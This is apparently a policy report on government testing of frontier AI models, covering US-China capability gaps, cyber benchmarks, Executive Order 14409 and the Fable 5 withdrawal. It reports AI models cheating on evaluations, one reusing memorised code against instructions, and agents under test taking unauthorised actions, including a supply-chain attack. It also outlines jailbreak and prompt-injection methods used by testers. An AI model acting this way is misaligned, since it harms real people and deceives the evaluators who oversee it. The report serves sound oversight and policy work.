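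The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published the results on 23 July, a few days before the developer was due to release the model's weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests:

- On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, which the strongest models managed on about 20 of 41 tasks.
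- In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

UK AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models. They warned that its overall cyber score was less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone. Yet in one of ten attempts, the model completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, but the result still shows that a model well behind the best can already be useful to an attacker.

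GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September, according to Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

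The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee, which had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, used this finding in their November report. The chairmen wrote in the foreword that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. They also cited Anthropic's conclusion that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

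Anthropic's figures support that comparison on one benchmark. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is too small to show that either model is better. But Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 matched it in August, a lag of about four months, which is what CAISI estimated.

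American developers had also improved their models by the autumn. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. A November test by the company Vals suggests a much smaller difference. DeepSeek's model completed 73 percent of the hacking tasks, and a restricted OpenAI model for trusted partners completed 81 percent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The models in the Vals test followed multi-step instructions on mock company networks, which may be easier than planning an attack on their own.

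CAISI's eight-month figure is compatible with the committees' statement because it describes the general ability of a DeepSeek model from April, while the committees were writing about the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August. The committees did not say that the gap was zero, and no evaluation of GLM-5.3 supports that. Their smaller claim is also in some doubt. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. If that is right, the old assumption of six months still barely holds.

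Most private estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than China with the United States. In 2026 the two comparisons largely overlap, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In the spring, Lyptus Research estimated a gap of 5.7 months in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

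| Evaluator | Models behind | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | about 4 |
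| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Open-weight models | Hacking | 5.7 |

CAISI reports the largest gap in general ability but one of the smallest in hacking. This is some evidence that CAISI does not simply exaggerate the American lead.

### Disputes about the tests

Suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda is nonetheless common. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably does, and contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the US and China widening, with an index from the private company Artificial Analysis, which shows the gap staying about the same. By September, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leading closed one on that index.

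CAISI's less favourable view of DeepSeek V4 comes mainly from three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not used: ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, is CAISI's own and is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair or whether its scoring favours certain models.

The secrecy is justified because a public test's questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on open-source programs with deliberately inserted flaws. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that the company examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the testers forbade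 it. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so public tests may overstate the abilities of both countries' models.

In response to the charge of selective testing, CAISI says it committed to its test suite before seeing the results. This rules out dropping tests DeepSeek did well on, but a suite can be unbalanced from the start. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the published results, counted as much as the whole field of mathematics. Another evaluator could reasonably choose other weights and get a smaller gap.

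To check that it was running the Chinese models properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and two of Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2. These checks make a faulty installation unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, and the largest gaps were in tasks where a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Results on such tasks can depend on the software that guides the agent and the limit on how much text it may process. CAISI used the same simple agent and limits for every model, which is fair in one sense, but some models may need a different set-up to do their best. UK AISI thought its own tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly for this reason.

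In at least one case, CAISI adjusted its set-up to help a Chinese model. It used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them, a larger gap than the one between most of the models in those tests.

The 2025 release is the hardest to defend against the criticism of political wording. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in it that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The release also listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, yet it reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. TechRepublic noted that DeepSeek's V3.1 had 97.5 million queries on the service OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model used for comparison had in its first month.

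Eric Hartford, a developer of open-source models, accused the government of using fear to protect American companies. He said the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. The release's main findings include neither, and the same is true of CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The passwords that DeepSeek's agents gave away went to simulated attackers, not to DeepSeek. However, a model that outsiders can easily hijack endangers its users even if its developer is honest.

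CAISI's 2026 pages on Chinese models contain no statement from Lutnick, and they report good results for the models as well as bad ones. For example, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although CAISI's automated search for new attacks had more success. CAISI would have had little reason to publish the good results if it wanted only to discourage Americans from using Chinese AI.

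### Which country's models are cheaper

The cost advantage shifted from OpenAI's model to DeepSeek's between CAISI's two DeepSeek evaluations. In 2025, GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

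Some models write much more than others before they reach an answer, so a lower price per word does not always mean a lower total cost. CAISI therefore compared the full cost of tasks that both models had solved. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input, less for output, and about a fifth as much for input that the model had already processed. An agent that repeatedly rereads the same files would benefit most from the lower price for repeated input.

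Each comparison used a single American model. In 2026 CAISI excluded every American model that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 or cost significantly more per word, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a sensible way to find the closest American substitute, but excluding expensive models makes a large price difference less likely.

UK AISI compared each Chinese model with an earlier American model of similar hacking ability, and found a far larger cost difference. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28, or about 45 times less. CAISI's figure is more useful to a company choosing between cheap models, while UK AISI's is more useful to a government that wants to know how much cheaper last year's best hacking ability has become.

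Mozilla's work also shows that open-weight models can be hard to run. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and few of the people who can download them have the hardware to run the model. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored about ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so the capability gap is larger than four months for a buyer that wants to keep everything on its own machines.

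### What CAISI added to private evaluations

Private evaluators could have told the government most of what it learned about capability. Lyptus Research published its estimate for hacking three months before CAISI did. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis track general ability continuously, while CAISI has published only a handful of reports. Other governments do some of the same work. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

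CAISI does have an advantage in its access to American models. For its tests of GLM-5.2, it had versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer layer of safeguards that blocks dangerous requests. An evaluator with ordinary access might count refusals as failures, which would make the American models look weaker than they are and the gap between them and GLM-5.2 look smaller. Some private companies get similar access from developers, but unlike CAISI, they depend on those developers for business.

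The government may also be better placed to judge biological risks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it does not show how much they would help an attacker.

CAISI's independence is useful because the other sources have a stake in the question. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in its claim to be two months behind. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and Mozilla campaigns for open models and has described its report as partly advocacy. CAISI has no product to sell, although it belongs to a department whose declared aim is American dominance. Its estimate is more credible because UK AISI, which answers to another government, got similar results when it tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

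Some of CAISI's most valuable findings may be secret. The House committees received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. Officials may know things about Chinese models that would greatly strengthen the case for the third premise, but outsiders cannot count them as evidence.

### Whether any decision changed

The US government took several of its main measures against Chinese AI before CAISI's evaluations. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. In March, Reuters reported that Commerce Department bureaus had barred DeepSeek from their staff's government devices. CAISI published nothing about DeepSeek until six months later.

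Members of Congress have used the evaluations to support positions they already held. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the 2025 report would win more votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The ban for civilian agencies became public only in October 2026, and it is unclear whether CAISI's work influenced it. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites the evaluation of DeepSeek V4, and the House committees cited the GLM-5.3 evaluation to support their recommendations. These citations suggest that politicians read CAISI's results, and the committees' recommendations may still become law.

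The government did not act on one of CAISI's warnings. CAISI reported in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused to develop attacks when it worked as an agent, and that anyone who ran the model could remove its safeguards. But the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models covers only closed ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A voluntary American programme could hardly have compelled Z.ai to take part, so the lack of action reflects the government's limited options as much as its attention to CAISI.

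A capability gap is also a poor guide to policy. If Chinese models are eight months behind, supporters of export controls can say the controls are working, and opponents can say China has nearly caught up despite them. The case for banning government use of DeepSeek depends mostly on who controls the company and where users' data goes, and would be just as strong if the gap were larger or smaller.

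The gap matters more directly to people who defend computer systems. When only a closed American model has a certain hacking ability, its developer can give defenders early access and block attackers. That protection ends once an open-weight model has the same ability, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If the gap is estimated at four months instead of eight, a bank or a hospital can expect to have half as long to repair its software. To put CAISI's estimates to this use, the government would have to turn them into deadlines for fixing particular flaws, and it has not announced a plan to do so.

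## Whether testing for dangerous capabilities makes a country more secure

Government testers have found serious flaws in American AI systems, and developers have fixed several of them. These cases support the fourth premise, that an institute finds security threats early. But the most important warning of 2026, that AI had become good at breaking into computer networks, came from a company, about a model it had built. There is also little public evidence that an institute's tests have given hospitals, banks and other likely targets more time to prepare.

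### From an agreement to a warning

For testing before release to protect anyone, six things have to happen:

1. *The developer agrees to take part.* CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. With the three agreements of May 2026, all five major American developers give CAISI early access, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. But a developer can withdraw, and a new or foreign one may never sign.
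2. *The testers get the right version of the model.* Besides a version without safeguards, they need one with safeguards to see how well these hold. If the developer keeps improving the model after handing over a copy, the released version may be more capable than the one the government tested.
3. *The tests measure the danger correctly.* A model may do badly because the testers gave it too little computing time, or do well because it cheated. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.
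4. *The developer gets the findings in time.* If testing begins a few days before a launch, there may be no time to repair anything serious.
5. *The developer fixes the problem.* CAISI cannot force it to, and a fix may annoy customers by blocking harmless requests too.
6. *Somebody warns the people at risk.* A hospital cannot repair a flaw it has not heard of. However, a public warning can also help attackers, so testers often have good reason to share the details privately first.

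The third step is hardest in biology and chemistry. Evaluators can let a model attack a mock computer network, but they cannot let it help somebody make a nerve agent, so they have to use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems. A model that answers these questions well may still be of little use to a person with no laboratory experience. UK AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems, and its research covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

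An early warning is also less useful in biology. A company can often install a software update within days, but a new vaccine takes months or years, so it matters more to keep the dangerous ability away from the public. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on one way to do this, removing hazardous material from the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins. The method worked, but its effect may not last if somebody retrains the model.

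Tests can do harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). The institute disclosed the incident and then tightened the security of its tests. A government that collects sensitive details about many companies' models also creates an attractive target for spies and criminals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

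### Flaws that testers found and developers fixed

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

CAISI's best-documented success came in July 2025, when it found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI's other defences at first seemed to make the flaws harmless, but CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the product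 before its launch but found these flaws in the released version, so the case is better evidence for government testing in general than for testing before release.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the safeguards that keep its Claude models from helping people make weapons. The testers defeated one version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed a request. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, by encoding harmful requests so the safeguards did not recognise them. Anthropic said it repaired the first weakness and redesigned its safeguards because of the second. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways to get past the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

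Most of these details come from the companies, which benefit from appearing open to criticism. But the accounts describe specific failures, some embarrassing, and what the companies changed as a result. It is harder to know whether private testers would have found the same flaws. The attack on ChatGPT Agent required conventional hacking skills and knowledge of how language models fail, and few organisations had people with both in 2025.

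The fixes have not made safeguards reliable. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. MeriTalk reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, released an audit in November in which investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used American chatbots.

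### How quickly hacking ability changed in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations so they could use it to secure their software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which UK AISI published afterwards, reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a mock company network that the two institutes later used to test Kimi K3. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site.

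Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can create a dangerous hacking model without trying to, and testers cannot limit themselves to models that companies describe as good at security.

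The table shows how often each model completed UK AISI's simulated attacks. The institute ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off.

| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| By May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
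| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three successes versus six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. UK AISI concluded that its estimates can change considerably when it tests a later version of the same model, which is why it matters which version a developer hands over.

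UK AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

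Zero Energy is much harder than the earlier networks. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started without login details and had to gain control of the computers in a fictional company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A successful attack cost about 60 percent less with the newer model.

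The result does not mean that these models could break into any well-protected company. The mock network had automated protection but no security staff to notice the attack and respond. UK AISI had also switched off one of Windows' defences because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, though Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's statement that the models still had no login details. Even so, the improvement is hard to dismiss, because GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack.

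Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's design, and it published advice on the same day as the results. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the results a significant step up and urged organisations to reconsider their risks. Here the sixth step worked roughly as intended, but late. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public learned what the model could do without its safeguards only after it was on sale.

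### How Mythos Preview changed the debate in Washington

Supporters of government testing could cite Mythos Preview as a concrete danger. Governments, banks and utility companies worried about it, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. In early May, reports emerged that the Trump administration, which had promised to remove burdens on AI developers, was considering a mandatory review of models before release. CAISI announced its three new agreements the next day.

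Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

The episode is mixed evidence for the fourth premise. Anthropic recognised the danger and restricted the model, so the country did not depend on an institute for the first warning. But Anthropic was also advertising its own product's power, and governments had reason to want a second opinion. UK AISI broadly supported the company's account and noted that its own mock networks lacked active defenders. An institute would be even more valuable if a developer failed to notice such an ability or kept quiet about it.

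### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In its order of 2 June 2026, the administration chose a voluntary process over a mandatory review. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with several agencies as they developed the approach.

First, the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security must develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, consulting other officials, including the director of NIST. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must consult several officials about this decision, but the Federal Register text does not name NIST among them.

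Second, a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model before everyone else so they can find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Some press reports leave out this stage of the order and describe the government's access as a month before public release.

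The order sets no minimum for how long these partners have the model before the public does, although the length of that head start matters most to them. CAISI estimates a four-month gap in hacking ability, so a power company that got a model one month before the public would have about five months instead of four to prepare for an open-weight equivalent. If the developer released the model to everybody one day after the company got it, the company would gain almost nothing from the government's 30 days.

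Third, the order establishes a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. It should confirm reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute repairs, which would fill the gap between finding a threat and warning the people at risk. But the order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

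Finally, the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This keeps officials from using the section to block a release, but they keep their powers under other laws and used one of them ten days later.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, and CAISI's own agreements would remain the main way for the government to examine it.

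Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and called companies to a meeting about it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

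### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

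Three days later the government forced both versions off the market. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. According to a company source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models after hours of talks. That evening the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone.

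In *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, Demir (2026) reports that the same source said Anthropic had completed testing with the government and had received approval to release Fable. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the executive order provides for such an approval. If an official did give one, it evidently didn't bind the rest of the government. Test results are of limited use if the officials who decide on national security haven't seen them or don't trust them.

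The withdrawal probably did little for security. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that even its own small Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. The withdrawal therefore barely hindered attackers, and it also denied defenders access to Mythos 5. A group of security executives and experts warned that the restrictions could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). However, Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, and the government never published its evidence. Officials also had some reason for caution, since a new bypass had appeared within days of the launch despite thousands of hours of testing beforehand.

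CAISI helped end the dispute. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company had trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol temporarily to approved customers, and that OpenAI had agreed. After Anthropic's experience, a company might not feel free to refuse such a request.

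Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. A testing institute could develop a similar scale and apply it to every company. Its scale would be more credible than one developers wrote for themselves.

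### Whether a security agency or a civilian body should do the testing

The case for the NSA rests on its knowledge and authority. Its staff break into foreign computer systems and defend American ones, so they know which techniques real attackers use. They may also know about flaws and enemy plans that they cannot share with CAISI. A secret benchmark will not end up in a model's training data, and it gives attackers no list of abilities to look for. Military commanders are also more likely to act on a warning from the NSA's director than on one from a civilian office with a budget of $10 million a year.

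But an agency that breaks into computers may want to keep a newly discovered flaw for its own use. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Somebody stole the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. With AI models that find flaws quickly, agencies would much more often have to choose between using a flaw and getting it fixed. The executive order does not require the NSA to give everything it finds to the clearinghouse.

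A civilian institute gains developers' trust more easily. Companies were already giving CAISI models with safeguards removed before the order. Natasha Crampton, who is responsible for Microsoft's AI policies, said CAISI's expertise complements the company's own testing. Foreign developers may be much more reluctant to submit a model to an American intelligence agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that these developers' governments might see such a submission as a threat to national security, and that secret criteria could leave developers unsure whether a model qualifies.

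A civilian body can also publish its methods, so outsiders can find mistakes or take them into account. UK AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, so readers know the models had an easier start than planned. A classified test could contain a similar error that only a few officials could notice. CAISI offers less of this advantage than UK AISI because it has stopped publishing its research.

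Civilian and security agencies can share the work of testing. UK AISI is part of a civilian department, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to Britain's equivalent of the NSA. The civilian institute runs and publishes the tests, and the security agency contributes expertise and advises the public. CAISI's agreements similarly allow specialists from other agencies to join its evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. Sharing the work this way seems better than the arrangement in the executive order, which leaves the decisive judgement to the NSA's director and gives NIST only an advisory role in designing the process.

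The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the same official both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The order's wording is not entirely clear on this, since three departments develop the benchmark together. If the federation is right, though, an error would be hard to correct, because nobody outside a small group could tell that it had happened. A threshold that was too high would let dangerous models through without review, and one that was too low would delay ordinary ones.

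The federation proposes that outside assessors check the standards, and suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that this would take extra time and resources. A more serious weakness is that the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. The centres would therefore not be independent of the department whose judgement they were supposed to check.

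It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order contains none. Rural hospitals and small water companies have the most to gain from early access because they have few security staff, but they cannot know whether they qualify without public criteria.

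## Whether safety work costs a country its lead

Government tests of a new AI model before its release have usually taken about a week, while China's best models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months. On those figures, the fifth premise, that an institute can do its work without eroding the country's lead, holds for the testing CAISI and UK AISI have done so far. The premise would be harder to defend if tests took months, or if officials often delayed releases at short notice. A further problem is that, in theoretical models of technology races, safety work can change how competitors behave, sometimes for the worse.

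### The case that testing slows a country down

The American lead is short, so even a modest delay uses up a noticeable part of it. If Chinese developers take eight months to match an American model, a month spent waiting for testers uses up an eighth of the lead. CAISI tests Chinese models only around the time of their release or afterwards, so the testing delays their developers little or not at all.

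Delay also costs money. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its successor, Opus 4.6, 73 days later. When models are replaced that quickly, a company that holds back a finished model for a month may lose customers to a competitor.

Testing also takes up staff time. A developer has to give the testers access to the model, prepare versions of it without safeguards, explain how it works and fix the problems they find. The engineers best able to do this may be the ones the company most needs for its next model.

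Unpredictable officials may do more harm than slow ones, because a company can plan around a test that always takes a week but not around a last-minute objection to a launch. After Trump signed Executive Order 14409, analysts said companies might have to rethink their release plans if they feared that national security officials would delay a model, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. David Sacks, who also opposed restrictions on Chinese models, warned that overzealous testing could hinder innovation no matter who ran it.

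### How long the tests take

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had published, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the entries by hand. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had a one-week window for each of the two Opus models. METR, a private evaluator, spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5. The list covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so these times may not be typical.

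Some rules and proposals allow more time for testing. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that developers might agree to tests two or three weeks before general release because none would want to be blamed for cyberattacks after skipping a federal test. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks".

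Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes a much longer delay in China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot for roughly six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment (Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The table compares these periods with CAISI's two estimates of the American lead, eight months for general ability and four for hacking. It counts a month as 30 days and assumes that the release waits for the whole period.

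| Period | Length | Share of an eight-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 7 days each | 3% | 6% |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 18 days | 8% | 15% |
| EU code of practice | 28 days | 12% | 23% |
| Executive Order 14409, maximum | 30 days | 13% | 25% |
| Assessment of Ernie Bot | about 180 days | 75% | 150% |

A test often adds less delay than the table implies, because the developer can prepare the launch while outsiders examine the model. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", which suggests the testers worked to the company's timetable. The agreements of May 2026 also cover assessments after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so CAISI can continue a long study after launch.

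The clearest American delays of 2026 came from officials' interventions rather than scheduled tests. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 18 days. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. Critics can fairly say that early access to models gives officials more chances to intervene. But in the Fable 5 case, officials acted on a finding by Amazon's researchers, and CAISI's tests helped end the dispute. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government's unpublished testing framework has delayed any release.

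Tests this short cause little delay partly because they leave a lot out. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Government testers with three working days face the same difficulty. The evidence that testing causes little delay therefore comes from tests that may be too brief to find a well-hidden danger. A more thorough test might take a month, which would still leave the United States with at least three-quarters of its lead.

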